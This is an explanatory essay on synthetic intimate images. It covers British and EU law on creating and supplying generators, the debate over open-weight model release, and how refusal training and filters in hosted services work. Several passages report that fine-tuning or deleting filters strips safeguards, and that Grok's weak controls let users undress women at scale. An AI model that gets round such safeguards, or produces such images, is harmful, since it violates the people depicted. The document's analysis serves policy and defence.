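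The domestic abuse charity Refuge separately found a similar rate through freedom of information requests to all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Twenty-seven replied in time, according to Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*. Those forces recorded 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026, of which 1,047 led to a charge or summons, according to Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap*. Even when police had identified a suspect, 56 per cent of cases ended without a charge. Almost all of that period preceded the creation offence.

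The super-complaint compares the 569 charges with almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025. These figures do not give a charging rate, because a report to a helpline is not a recorded crime. The complaint's evidence about investigations is more useful. In nearly 80 per cent of its 23 detailed case studies, victims described problems with evidence, including failures to identify suspects or to seize and examine devices. People who contribute to a complaint are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, but these cases still suggest that the police often fail to examine devices even when a victim has come forward. An investigation of private creation depends almost entirely on that examination.

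None of these totals separates people charged only with creation from the rest, or gives the number convicted. Separate counts should be possible, since West Midlands Police list creating and requesting under separate offence codes. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded in each of the past three years. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, could point only to published figures on threats to share intimate images. The police expect more reports, and the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* gives the new creation offence as one reason. Reports could rise even if no more people were making images, because victims can now report conduct that used to be lawful.

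### Is an adapter an image?

Suppose the man has not yet made a picture but has trained an adapter, a small file of extra weights, on twenty ordinary photographs of his colleague's face. If he loaded it into an open-weight model that can draw nudes, he could produce sexual pictures of her. Under section 138, an "image" includes data stored by any means that is "capable of conversion into an image". Read literally, this might cover the adapter, which would make him guilty before he generated anything.

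There is a sensible argument for that reading. He has prepared everything specific to her, and would only need to type a few words to produce an image. The colleague might find the adapter more alarming than a single picture, since it can produce any number of them.

But a court would probably take "conversion" to mean recovering a picture that the data already specify, as when software opens a compressed file. Read literally, the word would make any ordinary holiday photograph a purported intimate image, because a nudification tool can turn it into a fake nude. On the narrower reading, the finished code that an image model passes to its decoder would count, because decoding it gives one particular picture. An adapter trained on a person's face would not count, because it specifies no particular picture. The user still has to supply a model, a prompt and random noise, and the same adapter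 could also produce pictures of her fully clothed.

The High Court in London considered a related question in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The picture agency Getty argued that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy of photographs used to train it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. She held that these weights were not, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs, even though training on them had changed the weights.

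By that reasoning, an adapter trained on a clothed woman's face does not contain a nude of her. The ruling supports the narrower reading because it distinguishes a file that holds a picture from one that holds what a model learned from pictures. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the test in copyright law is whether something is a copy. Section 138 is about what data can become, and weights that store no picture may still help to produce one.

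An adapter trained so heavily on one fake nude that it reproduced the picture almost every time could be a harder case, because it would work much like a compressed copy. The absence of a stored photograph was central to the Getty ruling, but here the prosecution could argue that the file did store one. The person who made the original fake would already be guilty, so the argument would matter most in a case against someone else who trained or copied the adapter.

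The man who makes an ordinary face adapter has probably committed no creation offence until he uses it, because the adapter is better seen as a tool than as an image. Separate British offences now cover making and supplying such tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on them.

### The developer's position

A literal reading would have had large consequences for developers too. A general-purpose model that has learned the faces of thousands of celebrities can produce intimate images of many of them. If its weights counted as images of those people, publishing the model might amount to creating thousands of unlawful pictures, provided intent was proved. On the narrower reading, a developer who trains and releases a model has not created an intimate image. The offence applies to the user who later makes one and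 to anyone who asked for it.

Someone who deliberately helps a particular user commit the offence may be liable as an accessory under ordinary criminal law. McGlynn also hopes a creation offence will put indirect pressure on companies, because it leaves no doubt that the images are illegal content that online platforms must address. But section 138, like the sharing offences, places no direct duty on a model's maker.

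## The case for putting the duty on those who make and supply the model

Someone who makes synthetic intimate images on a laptop is hard to catch, but he did not build the model he used. Somebody trained it, somebody else may have adapted it for sexual images, and a website offered it for download. Supporters of a supply offence want the law to act against these suppliers because there are few of them and they have to be visible to attract users. A single case against a supplier can remove a tool that thousands of people use.

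Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They link 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, which is about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight had manipulated pictures on a live page, and some of the other results may be sites using a politician's name to attract search traffic. But 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a member's name and portrait or biography beside a link to a generation tool. Such a page invites visitors to make a fake of a particular woman but may contain no intimate image itself, so laws against sharing these images or requiring their removal are poorly suited to it.

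Shultz and colleagues argue that European rules apply only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They also argue that the rules place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties too. In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) made a similar case for the European ban, arguing that existing laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, mainly address how the images spread.

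The argument is stronger for apps than for open-weight models. A company selling subscriptions has income to lose, and two such businesses blocked British visitors in 2024 when the government had only announced a creation offence. An open-weight model stays in use after its publisher deletes the page, and users can cheaply fine-tune their own versions. A law on supply can therefore do more about people who depend on somebody else's tool than about people who can train their own.

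### The British offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes it as a ban on nudification tools, but its wording covers much more than apps. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images.

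"Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which covers both model weights and adapters. A generator can also be a thing for "facilitating the creation" of the images, so an adapter qualifies even though it can't produce images without a base model. Read literally, the words could cover a collection of training pictures or a written tutorial. Because the definition is so wide, the law's scope depends almost entirely on the words "for use as".

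A photo editor can produce fake nudes, but few people would say its maker supplies it for that purpose. The Act's test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for use as a generator, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the defendant privately intended. A court would probably look at the tool's name, its advertising, the sample pictures, the training data and where the defendant offered it. A disclaimer against misuse would do little to help the defendant if all of these suggested that the tool was meant to be used as a generator.

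The test applies to each person's conduct separately, so supplying the same file can be lawful for one person and criminal for another. Suppose a company releases a general image model, and a man posts the file in a forum in reply to somebody who wants to make a nude image of a colleague. A reasonable person might well think he supplied it as a generator of such images, even though the company did not.

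A person who makes or adapts a generator commits the offence even without supplying it to anyone. The man who trained an adapter on his colleague's photographs probably has not created an image under section 138, but he may have made a generator, if his messages or the model he paired it with show what the adapter was for. The maximum sentence for making the generator is three years, six times the maximum for creating an image. A jury can also try the generator offence, so the police can seek the general search warrant that they cannot get for the creation offence. The generator offence does not cover a man who only downloads and keeps somebody else's nudification tool, because he has not made, adapted or supplied anything.

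Parliament was stricter about models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. According to Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, the offence proposed in the same bill covered possessing such a generator as well as adapting or supplying one. Investigators would therefore not need to show who built it. One justification for the difference is that adults, unlike children, can consent to synthetic intimate images of themselves.

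Consent matters in section 66I only as part of a defence. The definition of a generator does not mention it, so a tool meant for willing adults is a generator too. The defence requires the tool's maker to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make images without the consent of the person shown. A service might try to do this by checking that the face in each photograph belongs to the account holder. Leaving out one reasonable precaution can defeat the defence, and the Act does not specify any precaution that would be enough. For a developer who publishes weights, nearly all the available steps have to come before release. Prosecutors could argue that keeping the weights private was one of those steps, and the Act does not settle whether it was.

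Further defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people who investigate crime. No defence specifically covers private safety researchers. A researcher who builds a generator to study it would have to argue that a reasonable person would see a different purpose, or rely on the reasonable-steps defence.

The rules for hosts are more forgiving. They protect providers of internet services that only carry data or store it briefly in transit. They also protect a site that stores a file for a user, if the site did not know the file was a generator when it was uploaded and promptly removes it or blocks access after finding out. The Act does not require the site to look for generators. The protection for storing files does not obviously extend to a site that runs the adapter for its visitors, and it does not apply when the user acts under the site's authority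 or control.

Company officers can be guilty alongside the company if it commits the offence with their "consent or connivance". The same rule covers partners and the people who manage unincorporated associations, who might include the leaders of a volunteer open-source project. Carelessness is not enough, whereas British workplace safety law also punishes directors for neglect. Anyone sentenced to 12 months or more must register with the police as a sex offender. British nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad. To convict a foreign developer with no British presence, prosecutors would have to bring the defendant to court and show that the supply took place in England or Wales.

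The Home Office published its ten-page police guidance on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence came into force. The guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot change what the Act means. It is intended for chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and civil nuclear police, and not for developers, though the Home Office suggests that other criminal justice bodies and charities may find it useful.

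### The European prohibition

The European Union used product regulation instead of creating a new crime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, the Union's general 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) has banned placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

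Article 5(1a) narrows the ban. A provider (broadly, the person or company that puts a system on the market under its own name) breaches the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. The provider of a general system breaches it only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

A system intended for intimate images can still be lawful if the people shown consent. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the legal provisions, calls for suitable ways to collect and demonstrate their consent. AlgorithmWatch's demands included a mandatory consent request for depictions of real people. The recital's consent checks apply only to systems intended for intimate material, so ordinary image-editing software does not need to get consent from everyone in a holiday photograph.

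For a general system, a regulator has to consider its design, training, architecture, capabilities and the features it offers users. Misuse is easy to foresee when a model accepts a reference photograph and was trained on many nudes. The result must also be "reproducible". If testers obtain one intimate image of a real person in many thousands of attempts and cannot repeat it, the provider has a good argument that it is not.

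The outcome must also be available "without requiring significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define. Typing a different request does not modify the model, while training it for days on new pictures probably is a significant modification. Loading a ready-made adapter is harder to classify, because somebody did substantial work to produce it but the user only has to add a file. If regulators count the user's effort, the developer of a base model has to anticipate adapters that other people will publish, but if they count the change to the model, the developer is responsible mainly for what the model does on the day of release.

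The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, and correct misuse that somebody observes or reports. Recital 12 gives examples:

- cleaning the training data
- refusal training
- controls on prompts and outputs
- classifiers and filters
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it

Measures are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is softer than reliable prevention, but a recital cannot override an article. What counts as adequate will also change as research advances the state of the art.

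Providers must also account for foreseeable ways around a safeguard that need no significant technical modification. This is difficult for open-weight releases because users can easily remove a separate filter. Data cleaning and refusal training are more relevant there because they affect the weights, though whether they hold up after fine-tuning is a technical question. When people do get around a safeguard, under the recital providers need only make corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source, which a developer cannot recall.

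The European ban covers fewer pictures than the British offence. It applies to realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A fake of the colleague in her underwear can be a purported intimate image in England, but the ban does not cover it if it shows no intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Unlike section 66I, the ban covers fake audio. Like section 138, Article 5(1b) excludes minor edits to an existing intimate picture if they do not increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown.

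Under Recital 14, these limits make the ban a proportionate restriction on free expression and business. The other recitals leave national criminal law and civil remedies in place, but member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. Recital 12 states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

### Fines and draft guidelines

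A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000.

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office handles systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also has power over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities will usually handle small nudification apps. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the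 day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services.

The same day, it published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had to comply before they could read a final version. Even the final version will not settle what the ban means, because the European Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

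### Bare weights, open-source licences and private users

The European ban applies to an "AI system", and a file of weights on its own is probably not one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately in the clause on scope. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

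A developer who publishes weights together with software that runs them and a page for entering requests has probably released a system. Publishing the weights alone probably does not count, and the duty then falls on whoever assembles the rest. Recital 12's mention of open-source releases does not change this, because a complete system can be open source too. In October, Shultz and colleagues were still recommending that the new rules cover the misuse of open-weight models. British law does not have this gap, because "information in electronic form" describes a file of weights on its own.

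A provider whose release counts as a system cannot avoid the new ban by using an open-source licence. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from the Act's requirements, but not those that fall under Article 5, which contains the ban.

The ban on use applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material. CMS (2026), another law firm, explains in its guide that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in the course of a "personal non-professional activity". The ban therefore covers a photographer who makes fake nudes for a client, but almost certainly not a man who makes one of his colleague at home for himself. The Commission's announcement that these systems cannot be "used in the EU" is too broad.

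National law has to deal with the person who makes a synthetic intimate image and keeps it. In a member state that has adopted only the European minimum standard on violence against women, he can download the model's weights and do this without breaching either European measure.

### Five cases under both laws

| Case | British supply offence | European ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification app | Almost certainly applies | Almost certainly applies |
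| Hosted general image service | Unlikely if it refuses such requests and acts on reports | Depends on its safeguards |
| Open-weight base model | Unlikely unless the circumstances point to intimate images | Probably not for bare weights; depends on safeguards for a complete system |
| Hobbyist's adapter | Likely if made for intimate images of real people | Probably does not apply |
| Site hosting adapters | Applies if it knows of a generator and does not promptly remove it | Probably does not apply to storage alone |

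The law is easy to apply to a nudification app, because the app's function reveals its purpose. A box where the user declares that the woman agreed would hardly count as taking all reasonable steps, or as a reliable way to demonstrate her consent. Finding the operator is harder. The AI Act applies to providers outside the Union who place systems on the EU market, but an authority still has to identify them and collect the fine. App stores and search engines are easier to reach, which explains the Commission's requests to them.

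A hosted general service such as Grok, the chatbot on X, fits the European test better than the British one. If a provider learns that many users are undressing women with its editing feature and leaves the feature unchanged, the misuse is plainly foreseeable under the AI Act and the provider has failed to correct it. Under section 66I, prosecutors still have to persuade a court that a reasonable person would think the provider supplied the service for use as a generator. The provider's knowledge of the misuse is some evidence of that, but advertising the feature as sexually permissive would be much stronger evidence.

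For an open-weight base model, the European test depends heavily on what the model can do on release. If it can produce a realistic nude from one reference photograph without modification, a regulator can call the outcome foreseeable and reproducible, provided that the release counts as a system. If a user would first have to train it on thousands of nudes, the developer can argue that this is a significant technical modification. The test thus gives developers a reason to remove the ability before release, even if others might restore it. In Britain, the developer's best protection is the model's general purpose, but promoting the model with sexual pictures of recognisable people would weaken that protection.

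The two laws differ most over the hobbyist's adapter. Under British law, someone who trains an adapter to turn clothed photographs into nudes and gives it away has made and supplied a generator, even without payment. An adapter trained on an actor's ordinary portraits has innocent uses, such as putting the actor in a film poster, so a prosecution would depend on sexual sample pictures or similar evidence. Under the AI Act, an adapter alone is even less like a complete system than a base model. The Act also defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, which would usually exclude a hobbyist. If another person builds a public website around the adapter, that person may become a provider.

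The British Act's protection for sites that host adapters depends on whether they know that the stored information is or contains a generator. In July 2026, a month after the British offence came into force, Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web on a European watchdog's tests of tools on a large model-hosting site. Seven of nine leading image tools would undress a woman on request, and only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. A report like this makes a host aware of the problem, but it may not establish that the host knew about a particular file. Campaigners would do better to send notices that identify individual files. The host would then have to act promptly on each, but would not have to search for copies that other users had uploaded under different names.

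A site that only stores other people's adapters probably doesn't count as the adapters' provider under the AI Act. Other platform rules still apply to it, but Shultz and colleagues want hosts to have their own due-diligence duties, which would require them to act before a complaint arrives.

### Vague standards and hurried lawmaking

Developers can fairly complain that neither law specifies what they must do. "All reasonable steps", "adequate" safeguards and "significant technical modification" leave a lot to a court's judgement, and the consequences of guessing wrong are serious. A large company can pay for testing and legal advice and keep a record of both, but a student may decide not to publish a model at all, even if a court would have found nothing wrong with it.

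Defenders of the laws can reply that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, and that a supplier could install everything on it while the tool still produced fakes. Open-ended standards also cause little trouble in the clearest cases, because anyone running a nudification app knows what it is for. The complaint about such standards has more force for general open-weight models. It also has more force in Britain than in the European Union, because a British developer risks prison and has to prove the defence.

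Both legislatures also moved quickly. The government tabled the British clause on 23 February 2026 for the report stage in the House of Lords, after the Commons had finished its detailed examination of the bill, according to a memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice. The offence was in force just over four months later. The European ban was added to a package meant to simplify the AI Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the package on 7 May, five months after the Commission had proposed it, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

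By February, Baroness Bertin had already proposed an amendment on nudification tools at the bill's committee stage, and the British government had promised a ban in its strategy on violence against women and girls. European providers had more than four months between the publication of the final text and the start of the ban, which was enough time for an app to close or a hosted service to add filters. But a developer training a new base model may have chosen its data long before either text existed, and replacing that data could mean training the model again.

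## The dispute over releasing model weights openly

Neither the British offence nor the European ban settles whether a company may publish the weights of a model that can generate realistic nudes. Critics of unguarded release argue that a developer who publishes weights gives up every control that could stop someone from making an intimate image. They conclude that a capable model should be released only with lasting safeguards, or stay on the developer's servers. Defenders of open release reply that open models serve research, art, privacy and competition, and that critics should measure the added risk against tools people already have. They also argue that a developer cannot be responsible for everything strangers later do with the weights.

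### The case against unguarded release

Critics first object that once a model has been downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor its use, cut off a user's access by removing an account, or recall the model. Casper and colleagues add that responsibility becomes hard to trace. An open model often passes through several people who modify and redistribute it, sometimes in different countries, so when someone is harmed it is unclear which of them should answer for it.

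Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, adds no adequate safeguards afterwards and then publishes the weights. The argument depends on the harm being foreseeable. After open-weight image models were released in this way in 2022, fakes of private individuals spread within months, so a company releasing a video model three years later had good reason to expect the same.

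They also read the English-language technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models and wrote to the developers of all ten. None of the reports mentioned a staged release, further training to suppress sexual output, or a test of what the model would do after hostile fine-tuning. One developer replied that it had filtered sexual material and tested for it, but gave no details. The others may have taken precautions without reporting them, since a company that publishes its failures invites criticism that quieter rivals escape. But outsiders can't credit a company with safeguards it hasn't described.

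Most of these critics do not want to ban open models. Kamachee and colleagues call powerful ones "likely inevitable" and think developers can cut the harm substantially without a prohibition. The child-protection group Thorn argues in *Safety by Design* that companies releasing open weights must carry over the safeguards they apply to closed systems. Closed systems rely heavily on filters, which users can delete after downloading a model, so a developer who took Thorn literally would have to build equivalent protection into the weights or keep them private.

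Shultz and colleagues call for extending the European ban to misuse of open-weight models. Their case is strongest where the model runs on a private computer, because the victim has nothing to report until a picture gets out.

### The case for open release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe the benefits of open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hospital can adapt an open model to confidential records without sending them to a supplier. Scientists can inspect the weights and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train. Openness also lets more people decide what a model may produce, whereas one company decides for everyone who uses a closed model. This matters for nudity because people disagree widely about when it is acceptable.

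The two camps overlap. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author on that paper, also co-wrote the one by Casper and colleagues, which lists wider research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights.

Developers also make a commercial argument. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), by Black Forest Labs, describes the company as the only European and American lab releasing leading open-weight image models, in competition with large Chinese firms. If the company stopped releasing them, many of its users would presumably switch to the Chinese models, which did worse in tests that Black Forest Labs commissioned.

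Civil-liberties groups are more concerned with who should be liable. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and seven other organisations, calls the harm "real and severe" but opposes holding a developer liable merely because other people can jailbreak, alter or abuse a general-purpose system. (To jailbreak a model is to get past its safeguards with cleverly worded requests.) One of the nine, AlgorithmWatch, had welcomed the planned ban two months earlier. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) asked legislators to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and not to endanger open-source development.

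The two camps therefore disagree less than their language suggests. AlgorithmWatch would excuse a developer who took adequate precautions, and Kamachee and colleagues blame one who took none. An Arkansas law of April 2025, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, falls between these positions. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The harder disagreement is over whether a safeguard counts as reasonable if a stranger can remove it by training the model further.

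They also disagree about whether licences can be enforced. Black Forest Labs publishes its most capable open models under licences that prohibit unlawful use and require filters, and calls these licences enforceable. Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms for open weights practically unenforceable. The company can enforce its licence against a business that has built a website on its model, by sending a takedown demand, but not against someone who switches the filter off at home, because it will never find out.

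### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release often ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step way to assess it:

1. Name the threat and the people likely to carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Estimate how easily the defences could adapt.
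6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The American government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, was similarly cautious in July 2024, when it recommended gathering more evidence before regulating open models, according to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*.

For intimate images, though, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed "considerable marginal risk". People had long made such fakes with photo-editing software, and one automated tool had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women before the current models existed. But users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop general image models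 from spreading, since many already ran on a phone or a laptop. They considered a crackdown on models tailored to intimate images feasible and warranted, so their analysis supports both general open release and a supply offence.

How much a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a company is about to publish an editing model that can undress the person in a photograph. The model adds a great deal compared with photo-editing software or a hosted service whose filters work, but it may add only sharper pictures compared with an open model that a million people have already downloaded. Every developer after the first can choose to compare its model with the open ones already available and conclude that its own release hardly matters.

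The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small additions of this kind can accumulate into a large risk. If ten developers in turn each released a model that made abuse 5 per cent easier than the one before, abuse would become 63 per cent easier overall. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh added risk against added benefit.

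Black Forest Labs has tried to measure marginal risk. It hired a testing firm, Cinder, to put nearly 4,000 requests, some in plain text and others with a photograph to alter, to its own five models and to leading open models from other companies. Its models showed less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of the others. But the company published the rates relative to the worst performer, so readers can't tell how often its own models failed. The company also acknowledges that the tests didn't measure what happens after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison made at release therefore cannot establish how much harm follows later. And users frustrated by a safer model can download a less safe one instead, as long as those remain available.

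### Why a model cannot see consent

Much of the dispute persists because a safeguard cannot block only the images made without the depicted person's consent. Neither the request nor the finished image reveals whether that person agreed. Two users could type the same words and receive almost the same picture, even if one shows a performer who commissioned it and the other a colleague who does not know it exists.

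In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says a system would have to recognise that an image shows a particular real person and then find out whether that person agreed to it.

Even recognizing a real person in a generated image is difficult. A model trained heavily on images of one celebrity can produce that celebrity's face when the prompt names nobody. Facial recognition software could compare the image with a database, but engineers developed it for photographs, and Redmiles knows of almost no research on how well it identifies people in generated images. A woman, her close friend and a stranger who follows her online may also disagree about whether an image shows her, and it is unclear whose judgement the software should match. Researchers can define mathematically whether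 a given photograph was in a model's training data, but they have no comparable definition of a likeness.

Checking whether the person depicted consented requires information from outside the image. Under the European ban, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Agreement to one picture last year would not cover a different one today. Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Tech Company Recommendations* (2023) describes most consent procedures as a box that the uploader clicks, and calls for actual proof. Software could attach a signed record of consent to an image, but Redmiles points out that this works only if the platform where the image ends up keeps and respects the record.

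The law can put the burden of proof on the person who made the image, as one critic quoted by Tech Policy Press wanted. A court can apply that rule afterwards using witnesses and messages, but when the model generates the image, the only evidence available is the user's word.

A hosted service can ask the person depicted to confirm her consent through her own account. When the model runs on a user's own computer, any such check is a separate program that the user can delete. A developer who publishes weights must therefore either leave in the model's ability to generate realistic nudes or try to remove it for everyone.

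### What lawful users would lose

Removing a model's ability to make sexual images also takes it from people who have done nothing wrong. Kamachee and colleagues note that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual images as abusive ones. EDRi and its partners fear that a broad ban would also affect sexual and reproductive health information, sex workers, content moderators and security testing, but they don't estimate how large these losses would be.

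Removing a model's ability to generate nudity probably affects some legitimate users more than others. Someone illustrating a leaflet on breast examination needs an accurate body but no particular face, and could use a photograph or hire an artist instead. A painter who generates figure studies is in a similar position, though the alternatives cost more. Neither wants to depict a real person without consent. But because image models can combine faces and bodies they learned separately, a developer cannot easily block nudes of identifiable people while still allowing anonymous ones.

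Adult performers have interests on both sides. A performer may want to generate pictures of herself for sale, and a model that can't produce nudity would be useless for that. She is also an obvious target for people who make sexual images of others without consent. In earlier research by Redmiles and her colleagues, some people who sold sexual images of themselves saw unauthorised copying and editing as commercial theft, while others experienced it as a sexual violation too. Takedown rules can also hurt performers, because activists have organised mass reports against sex workers' lawful content.

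Redmiles's team also interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual images with AI. Three described making intimate images of people without consent, and several others had turned down requests to do so. One had no interest in sexual content but had found the most active technical help in these communities. The interviews show that lawful and abusive users learn from one another in the same places, but the sample is too small, and the subject too incriminating, to establish how common abuse is. Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that when companies respond to regulation by banning sexual content in general, the activity can move to parts of the internet where outsiders have the least control over it.

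Safety researchers need open weights to test how a model behaves after somebody alters it, and some experiments require a model without filters. But criminal law can obstruct this research even when the weights are public. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that no American federal law protects people who test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. Images of adults are easier to study because testers can recruit volunteers. Staged release would give vetted researchers early access, though Kamachee and colleagues warn that it may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

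### The facts that would narrow the dispute

Both sides care how long safeguards last. Casper and colleagues note that even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may lose its safeguards after a few minutes and tens of dollars' worth of computing. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs. If safeguards are fragile, critics will conclude that developers should keep capable models private, while defenders can conclude that safeguards inconvenience honest users and determined abusers remove them. A lasting safeguard would give the critics what they want, but it would also restrict lawful users the most, because the painter and the performer could not remove it by fine-tuning either.

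The value of limiting releases also depends on how much abuse relies on open weights. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse images, which has observed that offenders prefer open models because they run offline, where there are few opportunities to moderate or detect the output. Yet the misuse of Grok showed that a hosted service with weak controls can also produce intimate images on a large scale. Customers of nudification websites also use a hosted service, but as far as Redmiles's team can tell, many of those sites run on open-weight models.

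Kapoor and colleagues expected people to go on misusing models they had already downloaded, even if every future model had robust safeguards. Some conclude that new limits are pointless, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They respond by comparing the problem to online piracy. Pirated films never disappeared, but one study they cite found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They expect obstacles to matter even more for intimate images, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill.

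The comparison is useful but imperfect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute and may keep looking. The piracy study examined how easily people could find existing files, so it is more direct evidence for moderation by search engines and hosting sites than for withholding a new model.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. Their example is a large collection of web images used to train several popular models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. Because so little can be done about a model after its release, new limits can achieve most before capable models circulate widely. Capable video models were already in wide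 circulation when Kamachee and colleagues wrote, and a few with open weights had become the main tools for making realistic intimate videos without consent. They still thought that the decisions of developers and hosting sites over the following months could influence how people misused the technology.

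## What refusals and filters can stop

The provider of a hosted service has several chances to stop a synthetic intimate image before anyone sees it. Companies have published some figures on how well their safeguards work. In the winter of 2025–26, the Grok chatbot's weak safeguards had large and public consequences.

### The layers of a hosted service

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his colleague to a hosted service and asks for a nude. In a service such as ChatGPT, a language model processes his request before the image model receives anything. Refusal training teaches the language model to decline such requests. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful replies, then adjusts the model's weights until it also responds correctly to requests outside the training data. Unlike a list of banned words, a model trained this way can take account of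 a whole conversation. But refusal training produces a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the model will sometimes comply when it should refuse.

An input filter is a separate program that checks the request, and the provider can update it without retraining the image model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that other companies can build into their products. It scores text and pictures for violence, sexual content and several other categories. No category covers consent or the identity of the person shown, and the filter checks only text, not pictures, for sexual content involving children.

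The service also has to check the uploaded photograph and the text together, because each can seem harmless alone. An instruction to remove a coat is harmless if the picture shows a shop mannequin, but may not be if it shows a woman at a bus stop. OpenAI says it analyzes pictures and prompts together in ChatGPT Images 2.5 to catch malicious edits. When it launched an earlier image model in March 2025, it promised "particularly robust safeguards around nudity" for requests involving pictures of real people, in a statement reproduced in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*. Blocking nudity in such requests removes the need to check consent, but it also stops a performer from editing a picture of herself this way. Checking uploaded photographs doesn't help when the model learned a celebrity's face in training, because the user doesn't need to upload one.

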